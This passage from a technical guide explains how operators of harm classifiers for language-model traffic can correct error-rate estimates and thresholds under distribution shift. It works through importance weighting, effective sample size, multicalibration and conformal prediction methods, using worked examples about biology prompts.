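The proper test is to compare each class's scores in an audit sample with its scores in the calibration data, as in the previous section. If the audit sampled some score ranges more heavily than others, the operator has to apply the sampling weights first, or the test will show a shift that isn't there.

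For benign prompts, the test should check the false-positive rate at each threshold in use. With 3,000 benign prompts in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic registers only gaps of about 3.5 percentage points or more, so it cannot reliably detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. Labelling many flagged prompts makes such a rise detectable. The stratified audit described earlier, with 895 labelled flags, measures the false-positive rate to within about 0.09 percentage points.

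The test is weaker for harmful prompts, because the same audit puts the detection rate between 65% and 84%. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the BBSE estimate. With 1.79% of prompts flagged, the estimated harm rate is 1.2% at the lower detection rate and 0.95% at the higher one. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate can affect it more. If an operator measured that rate from only 3,000 benign prompts and found 30 flags, its interval would run from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the estimated harm rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.5% across that interval.

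An operator can therefore run the audit's intervals through the formula and see whether the decision changes. If the same threshold makes sense at both ends of the resulting range, the correction is safe to use until the next audit. If benign prompts clearly score differently from before, the operator should stop using the flagged share to estimate the harm rate, and either label flagged live prompts or recalibrate on the audit sample.

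## Reweighting old labels when the inputs change

When a biology department joins a service, the benign prompts change but the harm rate may barely change, so a correction for the harm rate gives wrong results. The old labels can still be correct, but the mix of prompts in the calibration data no longer matches live traffic. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving each old prompt more or less weight, depending on how common such prompts are now. It requires unlabelled live prompts but no new labels.

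### The weighting identity

Covariate shift changes the mix of prompts, p(*x*), but not p(*y*|*x*), the chance that a given prompt is harmful. The importance weight of a prompt is the ratio of its new frequency to its old one:

w(*x*) = p_live(*x*) / p_old(*x*)

Take any quantity g(*x*, *y*) that depends on a prompt and its label, such as 1 if the classifier wrongly flags the prompt and 0 otherwise. Its average in live traffic is

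Σ p_live(*x*) p(*y*|*x*) g(*x*, *y*) = Σ p_old(*x*) p(*y*|*x*) w(*x*) g(*x*, *y*)

The operator can compute the right-hand side, which is the average of w × g over the calibration data. The step from left to right multiplies and divides by p_old(*x*), so it fails for prompts whose old frequency is zero. It also relies on the covariate-shift assumption that p(*y*|*x*) is the same on both sides. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied this identity to fitting statistical models, and it works equally well for error rates. To estimate a false-positive rate, the operator divides the weighted number of flagged benign prompts by the weighted number of all benign prompts.

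Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 benign prompts, of which 90% are everyday questions and 10% are about biology. In live traffic the shares are 20% and 80%.

| Topic | Labelled prompts | Old share | Live share | Weight | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.5% |
| Biology | 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 6% |

old rate = 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 6% = 1.05%

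live rate = 0.20 × 0.5% + 0.80 × 6% = 4.9%

The classifier treats each kind of prompt as before, but its false-positive rate is nearly five times as high. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the classifier still catches 80% of them, precision falls from 43% to 14%.

### What the weights cost

The estimate of 4.9% depends almost entirely on the 100 biology prompts. The effective sample size measures this loss:

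effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

So the 1,000 old labels give about as much precision as 155 labels from live traffic. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors, and here the classifier is wrong most often on the heavily weighted prompts. With six false alarms among 100 biology prompts, the 95% interval for biology runs from 2.2% to 12.6%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 10.2%.

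Labelling another 100 benign biology prompts would double the effective sample size to about 308. Another 100 everyday prompts would leave it at 155.

The detection rate has its own effective sample size, which is usually much smaller. If the calibration set also has 100 harmful prompts with the same shift in topics, their effective sample size is about 16, and an estimated detection rate of 80% could be off by 20 points either way.

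Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect this cost to the distance between the two distributions. The weights always average 1 over the old distribution, and their variance is

variance of w = d₂ − 1

Here d₂ is the average squared weight. It equals the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the biology example d₂ is 6.44, and dividing 1,000 by 6.44 gives 155 again. For *m* labels and bounded weights, their upper bound on the estimation error scales roughly as √(d₂/*m*). They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so the dependence on d₂ is not due to a weakness in the proof.

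The usefulness of reweighted labels depends on the average squared weight, not the largest one. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The weights grow without limit far out in the tail, but almost no data fall there. The average squared weight, d₂, works out to 1.0025, so 1,000 labels would still have an effective sample size of 997.

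Weighting works much less well when the old data are narrower than the new. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the old data had 0.3 times the spread of the new, and a classifier trained with the exact weights still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times the spread, it learned fairly quickly. For bell curves, d₂ becomes infinite when the old spread falls below about 0.71 times the new. A calibration set that is more varied than live traffic is therefore much more useful than one that is less varied.

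### Recalibrating with weights

The same weights can refit a temperature or Platt scaling. The operator multiplies each old prompt's loss by its weight and picks the parameters that minimise the weighted total:

minimise Σ w(*x*_i) × loss(*y*_i, rescaled score_i)

In the first section's example, two kinds of prompt both scored 0.8, with 95% of one kind harmful and 35% of the other, and their proportions swapped from three to one to one to three. The weights are 1/3 and 3, and the weighted share of harmful prompts in the old data is

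0.75 × 1/3 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.35 = 0.50

Refitting the curve with these weights would move the score towards 0.5 without any new labels. Both kinds of prompt would still get the same score, though, and it would be wrong for each kind. An operator who can tell the two kinds apart and has enough labels for each does better to fit a separate curve for each.

*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) recalibrates by minimising a weighted calibration error. Its bound on the variance of that error also depends on the Rényi divergence. A control variate, which is a quantity whose true average is known, can reduce the variance. The weight can be used for this because it should average 1. If the sampled weights average 1.2, the sample probably has too many heavily weighted prompts, and the operator can adjust the estimate accordingly.

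Temperature and Platt scaling fit only one or two parameters, so they can work with a small effective sample. A weighted reliability table with ten bins needs far more labels.

### Retraining with weights

Weights are least dependable when the operator uses them to retrain the classifier. Shimodaira showed that they help only if the model is too simple to represent the true relationship between prompts and labels. Such a model must make some errors, and the weights shift them to prompts that are now rare. If the model can represent the true relationship, the unweighted fit is best in large samples. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that for kernel methods, a family of flexible models, the unweighted fit already learns at the best possible rate when the weights are bounded. Weighting improves the rate only when the weights are unbounded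 but the average of their squares is finite.

Deep networks can fit nearly any training set, and Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights lose their effect on these networks as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

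A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering the usual cross-entropy loss just by making its logits larger. As the logits grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including three copies of it, which doesn't change which examples are closest, so the boundary settles in the same place. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

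Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially for examples the model already gets right. With a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the margin, the weights do affect the final boundary. On two image datasets, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical example, the cube of the standard weight worked best, so the standard weights may not be the right choice even when weighting works.

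How much of this applies to a harm classifier depends on how long the operator trains it. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the training data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. A guard model fine-tuned briefly would probably still respond to the weights, but by an amount that depends on when training stops, which is an awkward way to set it. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not.

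Byrd and Lipton did change the network's predictions by removing part of one class from the training set, and weighting the loss did not undo the change. In the biology example, matching live traffic this way means keeping all 100 biology prompts but only 25 of the 900 everyday ones, so it makes sense only for an operator with labels to spare.

None of this affects the other two uses. Estimating an error rate involves no training, and a single temperature can't fit every label perfectly, so the weights still affect the result however long the fitting runs. An operator with shifted inputs should generally recalibrate and move the threshold first, and retrain only if the scores also rank inputs poorly.

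### Estimating the weights

With two topics, the operator can get the weights by counting. For text in general, the usual method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell live prompts from old ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn its output into a weight with Bayes' rule:

w(*x*) = [P(live|*x*) / P(old|*x*)] × (number of old prompts / number of live prompts)

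Suppose the operator trains the domain classifier on the 1,000 old prompts and 10,000 live ones. Of the biology prompts, 100 are old and 8,000 are live, so an ideal classifier gives each a 98.8% chance of being live, or odds of 80 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1,000/10,000 gives each old biology prompt a weight of 8.

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Leaving it out makes every weight ten times too large, an error that cancels if the operator divides by the total weight. It doesn't cancel if the operator also clips the weights, replacing any weight above a maximum with that maximum. With a maximum of 10, the uncorrected weights of 80 and 2.2 become 10 and 2.2, and the estimated false-positive rate is 2.3% instead of 4.9%. Leong lists clipping without the correction among the caveats to the weighted thresholds in the safety-classifier benchmark.

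The domain classifier also has to be well calibrated, especially for probabilities near 1. If it gave biology prompts a 99.5% chance of being live instead of 98.8%, their weight would be 20 instead of 8. A flexible classifier can also memorise its training examples, which makes the weights of the old prompts too small. The operator can avoid this by splitting the old prompts into parts and weighting each part with a domain classifier trained on the others.

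Direct methods skip the domain classifier and fit the ratio itself. One version picks the function w that minimises

average of w² over old prompts − 2 × average of w over live prompts

Up to a constant, this is the average squared error between w and the true ratio. If w can take only one value per topic, the best value is the topic's live share divided by its old share, which gives 0.22 and 8. Kernel mean matching instead picks weights so that the weighted averages of many features in the old data match their averages in live traffic. These methods are less sensitive to probabilities near 1, but they still have to estimate the ratio. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* points out that this is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard in high dimensions.

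Text has a great many dimensions. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw prompts, so they first convert each prompt to an embedding, which typically has 384, 768 or 1,024 coordinates. Even then, the weights can be very uneven. Suppose the 384 coordinates were independent bell curves and each one's mean shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each coordinate alone would have a d₂ of 1.01, but the values multiply:

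1.01005^384 ≈ 46

The 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 22. If each coordinate shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation, d₂ would be in the millions. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true figure could be quite different, but many small shifts can together make the weights useless. This has happened with safety classifiers' embeddings, as the next section describes.

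The operator can reduce the dimension further. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares weights based on the full input, on the model's last internal layer, and on its sorted output scores. The smaller representations make the ratio easier to estimate but can introduce bias, which the full input does not. For a harm classifier, the smallest useful representation is the harm score. Sorting the output scores is a mistake with only two classes, because harm scores of 0.02 and 0.98 give the same sorted pair.

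Weighting by the harm score alone assumes that the calibration curve from the previous section is stable, and this assumption fails when different kinds of prompt share a score. A sensible compromise is to weight by the score together with a few features reviewers consider relevant, such as topic, language and length.

The operator can test any set of weights without labels. Whether the classifier flags a prompt depends only on the prompt, so the share flagged in the old data, after weighting, should match the share flagged in live traffic. In the biology example, with 1% of prompts harmful and 80% of those caught, the weighted data imply a flagged share of about 5.7%. If the classifier flags 9% of live prompts, the weights don't fully account for the change in inputs. Agreement is weaker evidence, because this test can't detect a change in p(*y*|*x*).

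### Coarse weights and fine weights

Fine-grained weights are so hard to estimate that a few weights for broad domains can work better. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to recognise the domain of each input, then average its predicted probabilities over the new data to estimate each domain's new share. In tests on 100 different mixes of images from 26 domains, thresholds based on the estimated shares did nearly as well as thresholds based on the true ones. The domain classifier can be wrong about individual images as long as its average prediction is right for each mix.

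Cortes and colleagues found a similar advantage for coarse weights in their simulation. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups, and gave every example its group's average weight. The resulting classifier improved faster with more data than one trained with the exact weights. The number of groups controls the trade-off between no weighting (a single group) and full weighting (one group per example).

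Coarse weights are reliable only if the mix of prompts within each domain hasn't changed. Suppose that 80% of the old biology prompts were homework questions, with a false-positive rate of 4%, and 20% were about laboratory protocols, with a rate of 14%, which together give the 6% in the example. If the new users are researchers and 70% of their biology prompts are about protocols, the biology rate is 11% and the overall rate is 8.9%, not 4.9%.

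Treating homework and protocols as separate topics would fix the bias. But only 20 of the old prompts were about protocols, and each would have a weight of 28, so the effective sample size would fall from 155 to 61. An operator should therefore split a domain only where the error rates are likely to differ, and should label more prompts in the parts that have grown.

### Calibrating for many mixes at once

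All these methods need new weights for every new mix of prompts. Multicalibration instead adjusts the scores once, using only the old data, so that they stay accurate under a family of mixes. A classifier is multicalibrated if its scores match observed harm rates within each of many groups, which may overlap. For example, among biology prompts that score 0.8, about 80% should be harmful, and the same should hold among everyday prompts, long prompts and prompts in Spanish. A weaker property, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score in each group equals the group's harm rate.

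The protection against shift follows from the weighting identity. Suppose the true weight is a sum of constants, one for each group a prompt belongs to, as in the biology example, where it is 0.22 for everyday prompts and 8 for biology. Write 1_g(*x*) for a function that is 1 if the prompt belongs to group *g* and 0 otherwise, and c_g for the group's constant. Then

live average of (*y* − score) = Σ_g c_g × old average of 1_g(*x*) (*y* − score)

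Multiaccuracy makes every term on the right zero, whatever the constants are, so the average score equals the harm rate in any mix of the groups. With multicalibration, the same argument holds at each level of the score, so the scores stay calibrated.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proposed using multicalibration this way and found it competitive with methods that estimate weights for each new population. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that multiaccuracy is already enough to compete with the best weighting function in the chosen family. If the true weights lie outside that family, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) bounds the error in terms of how far outside they are. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) studies when a multicalibrated predictor is nearly optimal on each new distribution.

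For a harm classifier, the main obstacle is again the number of labels. If 1% of the old biology prompts were harmful, 100 of them would include about one harmful prompt, far too few to calibrate the scores for biology. Multicalibration can't add information about a rare group, but it shows the operator which groups need more labels before one of them grows to 80% of traffic. It doesn't protect against shifts within a group, such as the move from homework to protocols, unless someone defined the smaller groups beforehand.

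Multicalibrated scores don't keep the false-positive rate constant, since a fixed threshold still flags more benign prompts when biology becomes more common. But they let the operator estimate the new rate from unlabelled traffic. If the scores are calibrated, 1 − score is the chance that a prompt is benign, so

false-positive rate = Σ (1 − score) over flagged prompts / Σ (1 − score) over all prompts

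The operator can then raise the threshold until this estimate is back within budget.

### When there is no overlap

Suppose the live traffic is 20% everyday questions, 60% biology and 20% virology, and the calibration data contain no virology. No weighting of the old prompts can represent the virology prompts. The weights are 0.22 for everyday questions and 6 for biology, and neither these weights nor the effective sample size looks unusual.

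The weights average 0.8 instead of 1 because the old data cover only 80% of live traffic. Many implementations hide this gap by dividing by the total weight, so the operator should compute the average before that step. A domain classifier may also hide the gap if it fails to distinguish virology from other biology and raises the biology weights to 8, so it is worth searching directly for live prompts with no close neighbour among the old ones.

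Dividing by the total weight gives an estimated false-positive rate of 4.6%. If the classifier wrongly flags 30% of benign virology prompts, the true rate is 9.7%. Without virology labels, the operator knows only that everyday and biology prompts contribute 3.7 percentage points and virology contributes between 0 and 20. Labelling even 50 virology prompts would narrow that range a great deal.

### When the weights are unstable

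A low effective sample size is the clearest sign of unstable weights. Another is an estimate that changes noticeably when the operator retrains the domain classifier with a different random seed or removes the most heavily weighted prompt. Operators often respond by clipping, or capping, large weights. Capping the biology weight at 4 raises the effective sample size from 155 to 219, but it also lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 4.9% to 4.2%. Giving every prompt the same weight would raise the effective sample size to 1,000 but return the estimate to its original, incorrect value of 1.05%.

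Clipping helps when the largest weights are estimation errors, but when they are correct, it underweights the prompts that matter most. Cortes and colleagues, who knew the true weights in their simulation, saw no benefit from clipping, and performance got worse once they clipped the top 1%. A careful operator would report the estimate at several maximum weights. If the estimates differ enough to change the threshold, the old labels aren't enough to set it and the operator needs new ones.

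### When the same words carry a different risk

A question about growing a bacterium may be routine on a university's internal service and worrying on a public one. If the policy treats the two settings differently, this is concept shift, which a later section covers. Weighting the old labels then estimates the wrong quantity, even if the weights average 1, the effective sample size is high, and the predicted flagged share matches live traffic exactly.

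New labels can reveal the failure. If 1% of biology prompts are harmful, the old error rates imply that about 24 of 200 flagged biology prompts should be harmful, give or take 5. If reviewers find 60, either the standard for harm or the biology prompts have changed. To find out which, the operator should relabel some old biology prompts, as after any alarm. If their labels change, the standard has changed, and the operator should replace the old labels instead of reweighting them.

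## Setting thresholds with conformal methods

Many operators set a threshold at a percentile of benign scores. Conformal prediction turns such a percentile into a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated or the classifier is poor. The guarantee requires calibration data and live traffic to be exchangeable, and a distribution shift breaks that condition. Statisticians have developed versions for several kinds of shift, but each needs extra information about the shift, and most require more labels or detect less harmful content.

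### A threshold from ranks

In split conformal prediction, the operator trains the classifier on some data and sets the threshold on other data. To keep the false-positive rate within a budget α, the operator scores *n* benign prompts and flags anything above the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 benign prompts and a 1% budget, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

The proof is short. Add a new benign prompt to the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new prompt is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The classifier flags it only if it scores above at least 990 old prompts, which means a rank of 991 or higher. Ten of the 1,000 ranks qualify, so

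P(the classifier flags a new benign prompt) ≤ 10/1,000 = 1%

Ties can only lower this probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version and shows that without ties, the error rate falls below the budget by at most 1/(*n* + 1).

Adding 1 to *n* matters when the sample is small. With 100 benign prompts, the ordinary 99th percentile is the 99th smallest score, and a new benign prompt scores above it about 2% of the time. The conformal rule uses the highest of the 100 scores instead. With fewer than 99 prompts, even the highest score is too low for a 1% budget, so the rule sets an infinite threshold and the classifier flags nothing.

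The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. For any one sample of 999, the true rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% has to set the threshold at the 995th smallest score, which flags only 0.5% of benign prompts on average.

The same argument works for misses, with harmful examples in place of benign ones. Suppose the operator has 39 harmful examples and flags everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. A new harmful prompt is missed only if it ranks last among the 40, which has a probability of 1/40, or 2.5%. The operator cannot use these examples to guarantee a lower miss rate without flagging everything. If a 10% miss rate is acceptable, the operator can set the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, because 4/40 is 10%.

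Conformal methods need at least 99 harmful examples to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%, which means about 9,900 randomly sampled prompts if 1% are harmful. The rule of three requires 300 harmful examples because its bound holds with 95% confidence rather than on average. If the threshold is the lowest score among 39 harmful examples, the true miss rate exceeds 7.4% one time in twenty.

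The harmful examples also have to be a random sample of harmful traffic. Every prompt the classifier caught scored above the old threshold, so a threshold set using only those prompts would appear to miss no harmful traffic.

### Why coverage over all traffic is the wrong target

Most work on conformal prediction deals with prediction sets, which list every plausible label for an input. The usual guarantee is coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label for, say, 99% of inputs. This guarantee is of little use for a harm classifier, because if 1% of prompts are harmful, a system that always answers "benign" has 99% coverage but catches no harmful prompts.

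Class-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each class. The prediction set includes "benign" if the score is at or below a threshold computed from benign prompts, and "harmful" if the score is at or above a threshold computed from harmful prompts. Each class has its own guarantee, so the operator can choose separate limits for the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

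Meeting both budgets usually leaves a band of scores where the set contains both labels. Suppose the running example's threshold meets the 1% false-positive budget, and meeting a 10% miss budget requires a lower threshold that 4% of benign prompts exceed. Per 100,000 prompts:

| Score | Prediction set | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | Harmful | 800 | 990 |
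| Between them | Both labels | 100 | 2,970 |
| Below both | Benign | 100 | 95,040 |

The operator could block the first group and send the middle group to reviewers, who would read 3,070 prompts to find 100 harmful ones. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the middle group, so a poor classifier meets both budgets by putting most traffic there.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Not every error is a plain hit or miss. A classifier may catch some harmful messages in a conversation and miss others, or the operator may consider some misses much worse than others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the rank argument to any bounded loss that can only fall as the prediction set grows. For a harm classifier, the operator picks the highest threshold at which

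(total loss on *n* calibration items + largest possible loss) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

In effect, the formula adds one imaginary item with the worst possible outcome. Suppose the operator has 199 harmful conversations, and the loss for each is the share of its harmful messages that the classifier misses. With a budget of 5%, the losses can total at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, including 1 for the imaginary item. The operator can therefore lower the threshold until the losses on the 199 conversations total 9 or less. With 39 conversations, the imaginary item alone adds 2.5% to the average loss, the same floor as before.

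Precision doesn't fit this scheme because it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, depending on whether the newly flagged prompts are mostly harmful or mostly benign. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method still controls non-monotone losses approximately if the calibration sample is large relative to the number of thresholds considered. Precision also depends on the harm rate, so even an exact guarantee would fail if that rate changed.

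A related method, Learn-then-Test, controls the error rate with a stated confidence instead of on average. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use it to decide when a language model that picks from a list of options should decline to answer. They test thresholds from strict to permissive and keep the last one that passes before the first failure. A threshold passes if a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered inputs is below 10%.

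They then tested these thresholds on shifted data, where the method guarantees nothing. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a learned uncertainty score, in 5 to 15 with the model's highest option probability as the score, and in 9 to 14 with ordinary conformal sets. The comparison is a little unfair to conformal sets, which guarantee coverage over all inputs, not accuracy on the ones the model answers. Still, the choice of uncertainty score mattered about as much as the choice of conformal method.

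### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift, the new prompt is no longer equally likely to have every rank. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by giving each calibration item a probability proportional to its importance weight:

*p*_i = w(*x*_i) / (Σ w(*x*_j) + w(*x*))

Here *x* is the new prompt and the sum runs over the calibration items. The new prompt gets the remaining probability, w(*x*) / (Σ w(*x*_j) + w(*x*)), which the rule places at an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score with at most α total probability above it. If all the weights are 1, this is the split conformal rule.

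The guarantee holds if p(*y*|*x*) has not changed and the weights are exactly right. When the calibration data are all benign, the correct weights under covariate shift are the ordinary covariate-shift weights times a constant. The constant cancels, so the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic.

In the biology example, the 900 everyday prompts have a weight of 0.22 each and the 100 biology prompts have a weight of 8 each, for a total of about 1,000. When a new biology prompt arrives, it takes up 8/1,008, or 0.79%, of the 1% budget. Each biology prompt in the calibration data would also take up 0.79%, so none fits in the remaining 0.21%. The threshold therefore has to be at least as high as the highest score among them. A new everyday prompt gets a slightly lower threshold because it uses less of the budget.

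Rare prompts with large weights can make the threshold infinite. When the operator treated laboratory protocols as a separate topic, each protocol prompt had a weight of 28. A new one accounts for 28/1,028 of the total weight, or 2.7%. This is more than the whole false-positive budget, so the threshold for protocols becomes infinite and the classifier lets every protocol prompt through. That satisfies the false-positive guarantee, but nobody would want it for questions about laboratory work. With a miss budget, the classifier would flag every protocol prompt for the same reason.

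Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using a regression model and a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test points without a shift, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create a shift. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, but it varied more from split to split because the effective sample size was smaller.

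An operator rarely knows the true weights, but a stratified audit has known sampling probabilities, so the operator can use it to set a threshold for misses without estimating weights. In the earlier example, reviewers found 416 harmful prompts, and one from the low-score stratum counted as 50 out of a weighted total of 1,000. A new harmful prompt from that stratum would have a weight of 50 out of 1,050, which uses up 4.8 percentage points of the allowed miss rate. The operator therefore cannot certify a miss rate much below 5% without flagging the whole stratum, even with 416 harmful labels.

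### When the harm rate changes

For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, replace the weight of each input with the class weight w(*y*) from the harm-rate correction:

*p*_i = w(*y*_i) / (Σ w(*y*_j) + w(*y*))

Here *y* is the label the operator is considering for the set, so each label gets its own threshold. The method guarantees overall coverage when the weights are known. If the operator estimates them from unlabelled traffic, for example with BBSE, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the weighted distribution of scores has no jump at the threshold. In a test on wine quality ratings with three classes, coverage with estimated weights was slightly lower than with the true weights, but clearly better than without weights.

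Correct weights can let a harm classifier miss more harmful examples. Suppose half the calibration data is harmful but only 1% of live traffic is. Without weights, a 99% coverage target lets the classifier miss at most about 2% of the harmful examples. With the correct weights, the harmful half counts for only about 1% of the total, so the classifier can miss nearly all of those examples and still meet the target.

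Class-conditional thresholds need no correction under label shift, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Both budgets therefore still hold at the new harm rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss this approach as an alternative to weighting. It requires enough examples of each class, but an operator with a miss budget needs those anyway.

### When the mix of domains changes

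If live traffic is a new mixture of known domains, the operator can weight whole domains instead of single prompts. Wang and colleagues, who train a classifier to estimate each domain's share, choose the lowest threshold *q* that satisfies

Σ_k share_k × (calibration items in domain *k* scoring at most *q*) / (*n*_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where *n*_k is the number of calibration items in domain *k*. The guarantee assumes that prompts within each domain look as they did before and that the estimated shares are right on average. Each domain uses up share_k / (*n*_k + 1) of the budget even if the threshold is above all its scores. In the biology example, this is 0.2/901 + 0.8/101 = 0.81%, so a 1% budget is just feasible and a 0.5% budget is not.

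Wang and colleagues also try a version for data without domain labels. It weights each calibration item by how similar its embedding is to the new input's and discards the least similar items. They support this version with experiments but no proof.

If an operator can recognise each prompt's domain, it is simpler to set a separate threshold for each domain. With at least 99 benign calibration prompts per domain, a 1% budget holds in every domain and therefore in any mixture of them. A single threshold for the whole mixture could meet the overall budget while wrongly flagging 4% of prompts in a domain that makes up a tenth of traffic.

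Lin and colleagues adapt weighted conformal prediction to language models, whose prompts can have extreme weights. They replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration data, so all live prompts share one threshold and a single unusual prompt can't make it infinite. They tested this on 16 open models answering multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several. The new method raised median coverage for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets.

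The method is harder to use with a 1% budget. Lin and colleagues show that the share of probability placed at infinity is between 1/(*n*_eff + 1) and 1/(√*n*_eff + 1), where *n*_eff is the effective sample size. In the biology example, the effective sample size is 155, so these limits are 0.6% and 7.4%, and the actual share is 0.79%. If one old prompt had a weight of 28, the share would rise to about 2.7%, above the budget, and the shared threshold would be infinite for all traffic. The method is also easier to use on multiple-choice questions with six options, because a set of two or three options still narrows down the answer. With only two labels, a set containing both gives the user no decision.

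### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Weighted methods need to know what kind of shift has occurred. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, instead corrects the threshold after each mistake. It keeps a working error level α_t, starting at the target α, and updates it after every decision:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

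Here err_t is 1 if the last decision was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. For false positives, the operator would apply this update to benign prompts. A false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. Every benign prompt that passes raises α_t slightly and lowers the threshold.

Whatever the data do, the average error over *T* steps satisfies

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (*T*γ)

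The proof has two steps. First, α_t never goes below −γ or above 1 + γ. Once it falls below zero, the threshold is infinite, so no false alarm can occur and α_t rises again, and the reverse happens above 1. Second, adding up all the updates gives

α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ × (*T*α − total errors)

The left-hand side is bounded, so dividing by *T*γ gives the result.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a 1% budget and 10,000 benign prompts, the bound is

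(0.99 + 0.005) / (10,000 × 0.005) = 0.0199

The average false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, three times the budget. Guaranteeing a rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target would take about 199,000 prompts. These are worst-case figures, and the rate would usually be much closer to the target.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Even at a step size of 0.005, each false alarm lowers α_t by 0.495 percentage points, about half the budget, while each benign prompt that passes raises it by only 0.005 points. Three false alarms in a row would push α_t below zero, and the classifier would flag nothing, including harmful prompts, until another 97 benign prompts had passed. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows alternating periods of flagging too much and flagging nothing.

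Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90% coverage. They show detailed results for four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. For these four, coverage over two-year windows stayed within random variation of 90%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor that bounds the error over shorter periods and doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance. Feedback is easy to get for stocks because the true volatility is known the next day.

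### Late and missing labels

Reviewers often label a harm classifier's inputs days after it scores them, if they label them at all. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study the case where every label arrives τ steps late. The update then connects each step only to the one τ steps later, so the process splits into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, for example, steps 1, 6, 11 and so on form one sequence, and steps 2, 7, 12 and so on form another.

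Each sequence has only *T*/τ steps, so applying the bound of Gibbs and Candès to each one makes the overall bound τ times larger. With labels ten steps late, the 2-point bound for 10,000 prompts grows to 20 points. On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, a one-day delay makes the bound useless for the first six months. An operator could instead update once a day from a labelled batch, but would then need 27 years to complete 10,000 steps.

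Performance can be much better than the worst case if traffic changes slowly. In simulations, El Halabi and Brandt compared the delay with how long past errors remained informative. The ratio of the two largely determined how well the method worked when the correlation between errors faded in a simple pattern. The ratio was less informative when the size of the errors varied in bursts or the data switched between regimes.

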